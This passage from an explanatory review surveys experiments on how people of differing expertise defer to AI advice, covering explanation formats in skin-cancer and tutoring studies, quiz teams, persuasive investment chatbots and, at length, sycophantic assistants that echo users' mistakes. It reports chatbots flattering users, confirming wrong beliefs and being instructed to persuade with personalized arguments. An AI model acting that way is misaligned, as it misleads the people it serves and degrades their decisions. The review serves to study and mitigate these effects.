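Most of the AI systems in the medical experiments gave a mark, a category or a probability. A language model can also give reasons in fluent prose, which might help people notice its mistakes or might make the mistakes more convincing. In two of the experiments below, written reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Inexperienced people usually followed it most, although the evidence that expertise protected the others is weaker than it first looks.

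### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from an AI model that was wrong about two of them. The figures here come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's web page *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

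The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. The others saw the prediction with a heat map of the areas that contributed to it, with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the other model's predicted diagnosis and told it to explain the diagnosis, so when the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong answer. The other model labeled one harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation noted that the mole's two halves had different shapes, a common warning sign of melanoma. The explanations rarely invented features, but they often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

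Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but people would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of help.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
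| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. The losses are bigger than the gains in every row because people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so most of their answers could only get worse. Their overall accuracy still improved because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how readily people followed the AI, if the photographs it got wrong were no harder for people than the others. People who saw only the prediction corrected a net total of about 28% of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up a net total of about 21% of their right answers when it was wrong. With a written explanation, these rates were about 44% and 30%, both roughly one and a half times as high. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing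 to follow the AI without making them much better at judging when to.

Deferring more to the AI can still help if the AI is accurate enough. If people responded to each right or wrong prediction as they did here, written explanations would help them more than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

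The evidence that written explanations increased deference is only moderately strong. Adding an explanation to the prediction did not significantly increase the gain when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or the loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11), but the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.03).

Poor explanations could also be persuasive. Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar photographs and written explanations. Among those they rated poor, written explanations of right predictions raised accuracy about 9 points more than similar photographs did and about 11 points more than heat maps. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that they were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

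### Primary care doctors on a harder task

Xu's team also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had practiced for six years on average. Their task was much harder, because they saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Without help, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four kinds of help. Written explanations seemed to help the doctors least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

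Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice and the lay people did not, but warn that the two studies aren't directly comparable because the tasks were so different. A more specific problem is that the doctors' accuracy was so low to begin with that wrong advice could hardly reduce it.

Suppose the doctors saw 100 photographs with wrong AI predictions and would have diagnosed about 12 correctly on their own. If they gave up 30% of their correct answers, as the lay people with written explanations seem to have done, their accuracy would fall by less than four points. Adopting the AI's wrong diagnosis for all of the other 88 would be neither overreliance nor resistance, and it wouldn't change their accuracy, because they would have got those wrong anyway.

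The doctors also made limited use of good advice. A gain of 21.5 points implies that when the AI was right and they were wrong, they made its diagnosis their first choice only about 30% of the time. They were much more willing to include it among their three diagnoses. The share of cases in which any of the three was right rose 43.5 points from 16.1%, which implies that they added the AI's right diagnosis about 65% of the time. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to let the AI replace their first choice.

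Comparing the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task is a fairer test of expertise. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. They probably knew more about skin disease than the lay people and less than the doctors, so they could count as an intermediate group. But no lay people did the doctors' task, so the study can't show whether people with intermediate knowledge are misled more than people with less.

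### Whether the least skilled deferred most

Xu and colleagues also found that people who did worst without help deferred to the AI most. They called a participant deferential if that person got no answers right when the AI was wrong. Deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Among the doctors, the gap was about 19 percentage points.

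This measure of deference partly measures skill, because someone who ignores the AI still counts as deferential if she misjudges both of the photographs the AI got wrong. Suppose all the lay people are equally skilled, with a 70% chance of getting any photograph right, and all ignore the AI. About 9% of them will get both of those photographs wrong by bad luck. This group will average about 58% unaided, and everyone else about 71%, because the two errors that make someone count as deferential also lower that person's score.

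Many people in the real experiment did follow the AI, which would make this false gap smaller, but the gap could still explain part of the 6.7-point difference. Yu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem among radiologists by measuring skill and benefit on separate cases, which would also work here.

The problem is worse for the doctors. A doctor who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has roughly a three in four chance of being wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037), but students could also score higher on this measure just by knowing less.

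### Tutors and novices judging praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 novices recruited online. Everyone first completed a short training module on effective praise. They then read what tutors had said to students who had solved a math problem, and judged whether it was effective praise. For example, praise that credits a student's effort is more effective than just saying "good job".

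Each participant then judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with advice from GPT-4. The advice was a verdict alone, a verdict with the relevant words highlighted, a verdict with written reasoning, or all three together. In each of these conditions, GPT-4 judged 16 responses correctly and four incorrectly. The table shows how often participants gave wrong answers on each of these two kinds of response. The top row covers the same two kinds, judged without advice.

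| Help | Tutors, AI wrong | Novices, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Novices, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| All three | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Novices accepted more of the AI's errors than tutors did, but their overall accuracy was higher (74.7% on average, against 71.2%) because the AI was usually right and they made fewer mistakes when it was. With highlighting, for instance, the average novice made 3.2 mistakes on the four responses the AI got wrong, and the average tutor made 2.6. On the 16 responses the AI got right, the novice made 1.6 mistakes and the tutor 3.2. In total, the novice made about one fewer mistake. If the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time,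 the tutors would have done better.

Chen and colleagues use the traditional measure of overreliance, which counts every wrong answer participants give when the AI's advice is wrong. Participants got more than half of these answers wrong even without AI, so the increase over the no-AI error rate in the top row is a better measure of overreliance. When the AI was wrong, its verdict alone added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and about 22 to the novices'.

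Written reasoning increased errors when the AI was wrong and reduced them when it was right (p = 0.004 for each), but did not significantly change overall accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on errors in either case. Written explanations also made lay people judging moles defer more to the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Seeing the model's reasoning may have made the tutors less resistant to wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, adding reasoning to the verdict raised the tutors' error rate by nine points and the novices' by four, and the remaining gap between the groups was not statistically significant. But the gap was 12 points when participants also saw highlighting, so it may have been narrower with reasoning alone only by chance.

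The tutors also weren't experts in the sense of being better at the task. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time and the novices 71.4%, perhaps because both groups had just completed the same training. The tutors accepted less advice than the novices, whether it was right or wrong, while the more experienced doctors in the ear-infection study accepted more right advice and less wrong advice. The tutors' experience seems to have made them more skeptical without improving their judgment about when to be skeptical. Age could also have played a part, since the tutors averaged 22 years old and the novices 39.

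### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

People who are highly skilled at a task might make better use of a language model. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in nine teams. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates before giving a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of the AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

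The teams switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of cases where they had been right, and missed a right AI answer in 3.9% of cases where they had been wrong and help was available. Both rates are far lower than in most of the other experiments, but the cases counted include many easy decisions.

The first rate is based on 666 right answers, of which the teams gave up about 11. In 604 of these cases, at least one of the two AI teammates had given the same answer as the team. In the other 62, neither had, and the teams gave up about eight right answers, or 12.9%. This is closer to the harmful switch rates in other experiments, though still lower than most of them.

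The second rate includes 820 cases in which the team was unsure of its answer and could easily accept help. Teams missed only 1.1% of those opportunities, but they missed 16.9% when they had been confident in a wrong answer. They did worst when one AI teammate gave the right answer and the other repeated the team's mistake, missing the right answer in 20 of 31 such cases. This suggests that an assistant that agrees with its user can do harm even when better advice is on the same screen.

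Gor and colleagues report that teams of middling skill best balanced overreliance and underreliance, while strong teams tended to miss useful help and weak teams tended to accept wrong answers. If so, overreliance fell as skill rose, rather than peaking in the middle, while underreliance increased. But there were only about 11 harmful switches among the nine teams, so one or two decisions could change a team's position. All the players were also experienced, so the weak teams weren't novices.

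### Beginners pooled with intermediates

An experiment on investment advice included people at four levels of expertise, but the researchers combined the levels into two groups. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans who had invested before to rank three pharmaceutical stocks. Participants then discussed the stocks with a chatbot running on GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a ranking chosen without regard to the participant's own.

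For half the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age or income. Everyone received the same evidence about the stocks, but 59.2% of the participants who got personalized arguments changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The personalized group also reported feeling more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness were not detectably higher.

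In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise seemed more susceptible to the chatbot's advice. The low-expertise group combined 35 self-described beginners with 117 self-described intermediates, so more than three quarters of the group were intermediates. The high-expertise group combined 79 advanced investors with nine experts.

This comparison, like others with only two groups, could miss a peak at intermediate expertise. The table uses the real group sizes but invented rates at which people changed their rankings.

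| Group | People | Middle peak | Steady decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 35 | 30% | 70% |
| Intermediates | 117 | 55% | 43% |
| Advanced and expert | 88 | 40% | 40% |
| Beginners and intermediates combined | 152 | 49% | 49% |

In both versions, the researchers would find rates of 49% in the low-expertise group and 40% in the high-expertise group, even though beginners are the hardest to influence in one and the easiest in the other.

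Rahman and colleagues could analyze the four levels separately, but with only 35 beginners, the difference between beginners and intermediates would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points. Such an analysis could reveal a large peak among intermediates but would probably miss a modest one. It also couldn't show who was misled, because the researchers chose stocks that investors could reasonably rank in any order, so moving toward the chatbot's ranking was not a mistake.

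### Checking an explanation or forming an opinion from it

Xu, the lead researcher of the skin study, told Zewe that experts and novices use explanations differently. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's explanation against their training, so they notice when it is wrong. Lay people rely on the explanation to form an opinion, so a plausible mistake can lead them to the wrong answer.

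Xu and colleagues also suggest why written explanations might be more persuasive than pictures. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs themselves, whereas a written explanation connects what they see to a conclusion. Once they read that a border is irregular, they may start to see it that way.

Some evidence from other tasks fits this account. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills cite an earlier study of airport baggage screening in which experts seemed to use an automated aid to confirm their own hypotheses, while novices used it as a guide. In their own experiment, they compared 11 medical experts with 10 novices and found no significant differences, but the sample was too small to provide much evidence either way.

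The quiz players' discussions are more informative. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted how the teams chose between conflicting answers in 307 decisions. The teams relied on their own knowledge in about 75% of the decisions and were right in 91% of those cases. They relied on an AI teammate's explanation in about 10% and were right in 83% of those cases. This looks like the checking that Xu attributes to experts.

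But superficial features of an explanation still influenced the players, despite their experience. Gor and colleagues found that the players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right, but it barely predicted which explanation they chose.

The skin study didn't test the mechanism directly, because it didn't record how people used the explanations. Making their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't be enough to protect people, since about half of the lay people had to do this. If Xu is right, the important difference must be whether people know enough to check the explanation.

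Explanations can also improve experts' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with plain AI advice and 82.7% of the time when the AI also explained its advice (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. These figures don't show whether explanations helped the dermatologists reject wrong advice or only led them to accept more correct advice.

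Xu's account makes no clear prediction for people with intermediate knowledge. They may know enough to have a diagnosis in mind but too little to notice a subtle mistake in an explanation. They might also recognize its terms and find it more convincing than a beginner would.

The lay people in the skin study may have been in this position. Before the task, they studied a standard rule for recognizing melanoma from features such as asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven color. The researchers told GPT-4V to follow the same rule, so its wrong explanations used criteria that people had just learned and barely practiced. This could have made the explanations more persuasive, but the lesson could also have helped people find mistakes in them. Researchers could test this by giving the lesson to a random half of a new group of lay people, showing everyone the same wrong explanations, and comparing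 how many right answers each half abandoned.

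## Assistants that agree with the user's mistakes

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed the AI's advice in advance, so everyone who saw a case got the same advice. But a chatbot's advice can change with what the user says. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with the user or repeat the user's view at the expense of accuracy. Because of sycophancy, users' skill affects the quality of the advice as well as how they respond to it. Less skilled users make more mistakes for the assistant to repeat, so they tend to get worse advice. Users with intermediate skill could get the worst advice if they state their mistakes more confidently than beginners do, but that is still a guess.

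### How a mistake comes back as advice

Take the user who sorted 100 hotel reviews, 60 of them correctly, with an assistant that was right on 80. Suppose she now tells the assistant her verdict before it answers, and it adopts her verdict in half of the cases where the two would have differed. One review might go like this:

1. She wrongly decides that a fake review is genuine, and tells the assistant so when she asks about it.
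2. The assistant would have called the review fake if she had shown it only the text, but it agrees with her.
3. She treats its agreement as a second opinion, although it only repeats her own.
4. She becomes more confident and stops looking for signs of a fake. If she asks a follow-up question, she states her view more firmly, which makes further agreement more likely.

The table compares her with a more skilled user who is right on 90 reviews.

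| Out of 100 reviews | User right on 60 | User right on 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, independent assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Advice right, sycophantic assistant | 70 | 85 |
| User's mistakes corrected, independent → sycophantic | 32 → 16 | 8 → 4 |
| User's right answers contradicted, independent → sycophantic | 12 → 6 | 18 → 9 |

In general, if *a* is the assistant's accuracy alone, *u* is the user's, and *s* is the share of disagreements in which the assistant gives way, the advice is right (1 − *s*)*a* + *su* of the time. Sycophancy therefore makes the advice worse for people who are less accurate than the assistant and better for people who are more accurate. (This assumes that the assistant gives way equally often whether the user is right or wrong.)

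The usual measures of overreliance can miss this harm. The sycophantic assistant contradicts only six of the less skilled user's right answers instead of 12, so she has fewer chances to make a harmful switch. A researcher who counted only harmful switches could conclude that this assistant was safer, even though it left 16 more of her mistakes uncorrected. Schemmer and colleagues' measures also leave out cases where the assistant confirms the user's answer, which is where sycophancy does its harm.

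*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that false confirmation can mislead even a perfectly rational user. If an assistant picks examples that fit the user's theory, and the user believes they are a fair sample, each example looks like new evidence, so the user grows more certain without getting closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone might guess that each number is two more than the last. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can't reveal the mistake. After three rounds, 29.5% of people who saw random sequences of even numbers had found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses and 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions.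 Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% found the rule with a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show. Batista and Griffiths did not test whether people's skill at such puzzles affected the results.

### The survival-ranking experiment

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) looked for this loop in real conversations. Its 60 participants, who had an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots, worked through four hypothetical survival scenarios. In each, they ranked items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers did not give GPT-4o the experts' ranking.

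They scored the participants' rankings and the assistant's recommendations by how closely the top six items matched the experts' choices, giving more weight to the highest places. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives their main regression results in plain terms.

| Difference between participants | Associated difference |
|---|---|
| First ranking 0.10 better | Assistant's advice 0.05 better |
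| First ranking 0.10 better | Final ranking 0.04 better |
| One more wrong item in first ranking | 0.26 more wrong items in the advice |
| Assistant repeated all of the participant's wrong items, not none | Advice 0.39 worse |
| Assistant repeated all of the participant's wrong items, not none | Final ranking 0.09 worse |

Participants started with 2.2 wrong items on average. Someone who started with four would typically get about one more wrong item from the assistant than someone who started with none. More accurate participants therefore got better advice, and participants whose mistakes the assistant repeated did worse in the end.

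These results fit the loop, but they don't show how much of it was sycophancy. The experiment never had GPT-4o rank the items without hearing from the participant, so it might have made some of the shared mistakes anyway. Hard scenarios could also have lowered both the participants' and the assistant's scores. Koyuturk and colleagues adjusted for the scenario when they analyzed final rankings, but they don't report doing so for the quality of advice. A list that repeats wrong items is bound to score worse, so the link between repeated mistakes and poor advice is partly built into the scoring. The link between repeated mistakes and final rankings is more informative, because participants could have rejected those items.

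The researchers measured task skill by the accuracy of the first ranking rather than by credentials. But they fitted only straight lines, so they could not have detected a peak at intermediate skill.

They also tested whether training helps. Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI, including a warning about sycophancy. A control group of 28 then learned five general rules for writing prompts. The other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request supporting evidence.

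The extra training did not reduce the share of participants' mistakes that the assistant repeated (p = 0.71) or improve participants' final rankings. It did make the assistant less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had. The odds fell to about a quarter of those expected from the control group's results, with a wide confidence interval of 9% to 73%. The assistant's ordering of shared wrong items also became less like the participants', but the trained group had started with a closer match than the control group, so regression to the mean could explain part of this.

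Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of the repetition may occur because language models tend to reuse whatever is prominent in the conversation. An item that the user mentions often may therefore return in the advice even if the model has no general tendency to agree with the user.

### Sycophantic assistants compared with correction and with no advice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) varied how sycophantic a chatbot was. They gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to fix, with a different chatbot for each program. Another language model, which had the solutions, gave both chatbots a list of the student's misconceptions. The researchers told one chatbot to support the student's beliefs. The other had no such instruction, so it usually corrected them.

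Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their programs' performance with the corrective chatbot, but only 5%, not significantly different from zero, with the sycophantic one. They asked each chatbot a similar number of questions based on misconceptions and relied on each about equally often, so the main difference was the advice. Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and students rated the two as similarly helpful and reliable.

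Bo and colleagues call the students novices. The students' scores on a five-question expertise quiz did not significantly predict how accurate their beliefs were after using the chatbots. But the study included no experts, and most of the students had taken or were taking an introductory course, so another study might have called them intermediates. Familiarity with AI seemed to matter more. The study scored students' beliefs from −100 to 100, weighted by confidence. Sycophancy lowered this score by about 22 points among lighter users of language models and by only about 4 among heavier users. The sample was small, so that difference needs replication.

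A larger study examined personal conflicts, where expertise is hard to define. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also included three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

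Cheng and colleagues measured participants' familiarity with AI but not their skill at handling conflicts. The effects remained when they controlled for familiarity. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, people with more positive attitudes to AI were more easily persuaded that they were in the right.

Neither study had a group without AI, so they show that sycophantic advice is worse than criticism or correction, but not that it is worse than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

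The chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, though 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further toward them. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and on tasks with a right answer, errors fell by 0.12. Telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of the shift away from initial leanings, but people still did not end up further apart than those who had no chatbot.

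Conlon and Schwardmann didn't measure expertise either, but participants answered two comprehension questions before each task. The chatbot moved people further from their initial leanings when they had got at least one question wrong (0.36 standard deviations, against 0.19 when they got both right). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it doesn't suggest that ordinary sycophancy does the most harm to people who understand least. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their leanings than others (p = 0.02).

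At ordinary levels, then, sycophancy may make advice less useful without making it worse than no advice. That fits the simple formula above, in which the less skilled user still gets advice more accurate than her own judgment, though it corrects fewer of her mistakes.

### Whether confident users get more agreement

How often a model agrees with a user could depend on how expert the user seems. Models yield more to wrong answers from experts, but much of the evidence is about experts the user quotes, not expert users. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, had seven models answer multiple-choice questions, then suggested a wrong alternative. The models generally switched more often when the user claimed to believe the alternative than when the user only mentioned it, and most often when the user credited it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.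 *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) also reports that models follow wrong answers more as the endorser's expertise rises.

Users' claims about their own expertise seem to influence models less than some other cues do. In Kumar and Chopra (2026), *Authority Bias in Language Models*, most of the eight models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from a "verified source" than when it came from a user claiming to be an expert. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that agreement barely differed between users who described themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced, varying by no more than 4.4% for any model. Stating an opinion had a much larger effect, and models agreed with wrong opinions 64% of the time on average.

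*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflict. A description of someone as able to work independently carries little social authority, whereas "board-certified physician" is a recognized position. A doctor who mentions the title might therefore get more agreement from an assistant than an equally skilled person who only claims to be good at diagnosis.

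A user's confidence may matter even without a title. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research in which sycophancy was higher when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and higher still when they expressed conviction. People seem to become overconfident soon after they start learning, so someone with a little training might state a mistake as fact where a beginner would ask about it. Training might also make people's mistakes more plausible, and Guo and colleagues found that models accept wrong answers more readily when they are plausible.

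The table shows what could follow, using invented rates and an assistant that is right 80% of the time alone.

| User | Right alone | Disagreements in which assistant gives way | Advice right | User's mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant novice | 50% | 20% | 74% | 64% |
| Confident intermediate | 60% | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| Confident expert | 90% | 60% | 86% | 32% |

The intermediate gets the worst advice, despite knowing more than the novice. Bad advice could therefore peak among intermediates even if everyone judged advice equally well. But this requires the assistant to give way to the intermediate sufficiently more often than to the novice. If it gave way to the intermediate in less than 30% of disagreements, the novice would get worse advice than the intermediate.

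This is only a hypothesis, because none of these studies compared how much assistants agree with real novices, intermediates and experts. Koyuturk and colleagues could begin testing it with their existing transcripts by rating how confidently each participant stated a mistake and checking whether the assistant repeated confident mistakes more often.

### Reducing sycophancy and what it costs

The most direct way to stop an assistant from copying a user's mistake is to get its answer before it learns the user's view. Software could ask the user to record an answer, hide it from the assistant, and then show the two answers together. This would also keep the assistant's answer from influencing the one the user records. In the survival experiment, teaching people to leave their assumptions out of prompts did not reduce the share of mistakes that the assistant repeated. Software could withhold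 the user's view every time, which people may not do consistently.

An assistant with a memory may already have the user's opinion from earlier conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that context from earlier interactions often makes models more sycophantic, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software would therefore also have to withhold earlier conversations until the assistant has given its first answer. This would exclude useful information, such as what a doctor learned by examining a patient. One compromise is to give the assistant the doctor's observations but not the diagnosis.

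Getting an independent first answer doesn't help if the assistant abandons it when the user objects. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 abandoned its answer on 17% of diagnosis questions after a wrong alternative was suggested. Developers could train assistants to correct mistakes regardless of the user's stated credentials, which would protect people who are confident but wrong.

The drawback is that the assistant would also contradict experts who are right. In the hotel-review example, the user who is right on 90 reviews disagrees with an independent assistant 26 times, and she is right in 18 of those cases. If the assistant never backs down, it will waste her time and perhaps talk her out of some right answers. Firmness makes much more sense with the less skilled user, because the assistant is right in most of their disagreements.

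Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants for physicians should stay open to correction, while assistants for patients should hold to their answers more firmly. A hospital could use its login system to determine which kind each user gets, so that nobody could get more agreement by typing a false title. But a real title doesn't guarantee skill at a particular task, as the most experienced doctors' mistakes in the ear-infection study show. An assistant would do better to change its answer based on the evidence a user gives, whatever their title.

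Training models to make that distinction is hard. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that was trained on examples in which users were always right and then confirmed wrong answers too. Training only on users who are wrong could instead teach a model to always disagree. To avoid this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used equal numbers of right and wrong users.

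Even with careful methods for reducing sycophancy, models reject some good corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models responded when a user hesitantly suggested the right answer to a question they had got wrong. With the paper's own method, which the researchers judged the best balanced, models accepted between 65% and 80% of these corrections, depending on the model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that interventions often involve a trade-off between resisting unsupported pressure and responding to genuine evidence, perhaps because the two behaviors depend on overlapping parts of the model.

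Tests of sycophancy should therefore measure both kinds of mistake at several levels of user skill. Researchers could write three simulated users for each question, a novice, an intermediate and an expert, each giving the right answer in some versions and a mistake typical of that level in others. Varying confidence and credentials separately would show which of them leads the model to agree. With two settings for each, every question would have 24 versions, plus one in which the user gives no answer. Running the tests would be easy to automate, but it would be harder to collect mistakes that real people at each level make and to check that the simulated users phrase them as real people do.

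Such tests also need many different questions. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in other categories. A test with too few questions could make a model look safe for novices only because the novices' questions were easier.

Users may not welcome a less sycophantic assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. On a benchmark in which simulated users pressed for wrong answers, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Nearly 400 people also used one of four versions to discuss policies or improve emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and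 trusted it less than the ordinary one. The final emails of people who used it were not detectably better.

People don't always prefer more agreement, though. Naveed and Fain found that making the assistant more sycophantic than usual did not significantly improve its ratings, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Users may already be getting about as much agreement as they like, which would give companies little commercial reason to reduce it.

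## Why the studies find different patterns

The experiments described so far seem to disagree about who overrelies on AI. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers defined expertise and what they counted as being misled. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study | Kind of expertise | Levels | Outcome | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | AI familiarity | Continuous | Switching rate | Middle peak, with an uncertain fall |
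| Horowitz and Kahn | Task skill | Continuous | Switching rate | Falls as skill rises |
| Kahn and colleagues | Mixed (cadets and public) | 2 | Switches to a wrong answer | Fewer among cadets |
| Goddard | Experience | 2 | Switching rate | Higher with less experience |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Experience | 3 | Accuracy under wrong advice | Highest for the most experienced |
| Kim and colleagues | Experience | 3 | Change in ratings after false alarms | Largest for the least experienced |
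| Hedman and colleagues | Experience | 4 | Harmful switch rate | Falls slightly with experience |
| Wiratchawa and colleagues | Experience | 4 | Agreement with wrong advice | No clear pattern |
| Rainey and colleagues | Experience | 2 | Accuracy lost to wrong advice | Larger loss among students |
| Roser and colleagues | Experience | 2 | Harmful switch rate | No difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Experience | 2 | Following advice, right or wrong | More among students |
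| Chen and colleagues | Experience | 2 | Wrong answers under wrong advice | More among novices |
| Rahman and colleagues | Self-rated skill | 2 | Changed answers | More among the less expert |
| Yu and colleagues | Experience | 2 | Average benefit from AI | No difference |
| Yu and colleagues | Task skill | Continuous | Average benefit from AI | No significant trend |
| Martin | Task skill | Continuous | Average benefit from AI | Larger for the less skilled |
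| Povyakalo and colleagues | Task skill | 2 | Cancers found | Best readers lost most on hard cases, partly by chance |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Task skill | Continuous | Final accuracy | Higher for the more skilled |

Nine of the 18 comparisons had only two groups, so they could not have revealed a peak in the middle. Four others used a continuous skill score but tested only for a straight-line trend. Only the remaining five could have found a middle peak. Horowitz and Kahn found one when they ranked people by AI familiarity. The other four ranked clinicians by experience, and none found a peak distinguishable from chance.

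These results are compatible because AI familiarity and clinical experience are different things. Even among Horowitz and Kahn's participants, AI familiarity and practice scores produced different patterns.

Some studies define expertise by how people see themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that novices rely on AI too much and experts too little, but the "experts" in its own experiment are people who consider themselves expert, whether or not they have credentials. People who are confident in themselves take less advice, so a group chosen this way might underrely on AI even if its members were no more skilled than anyone else.

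Even among studies that measure expertise by years of experience, "intermediate" can mean different things. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, puts readers with five to nine years of experience in its medium group. The moderately experienced readers in the aneurysm study had two to three years in neuroradiology, so the review would have put them in its lowest group.

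### How losses can peak when deference doesn't

The choice of outcome can create or remove a middle peak even when the kind of expertise stays the same. Wrong advice can only take away right answers that a person would have given alone. The number of right answers lost per 100 cases with wrong advice is therefore

100 × share right alone × share of those right answers abandoned.

The table applies this to three invented users and a task with many possible answers, such as naming a skin disease from a photograph.

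| User | Right alone | Right answers abandoned | Lost per 100 cases | Kept per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% | 27.5 | 27.5 |
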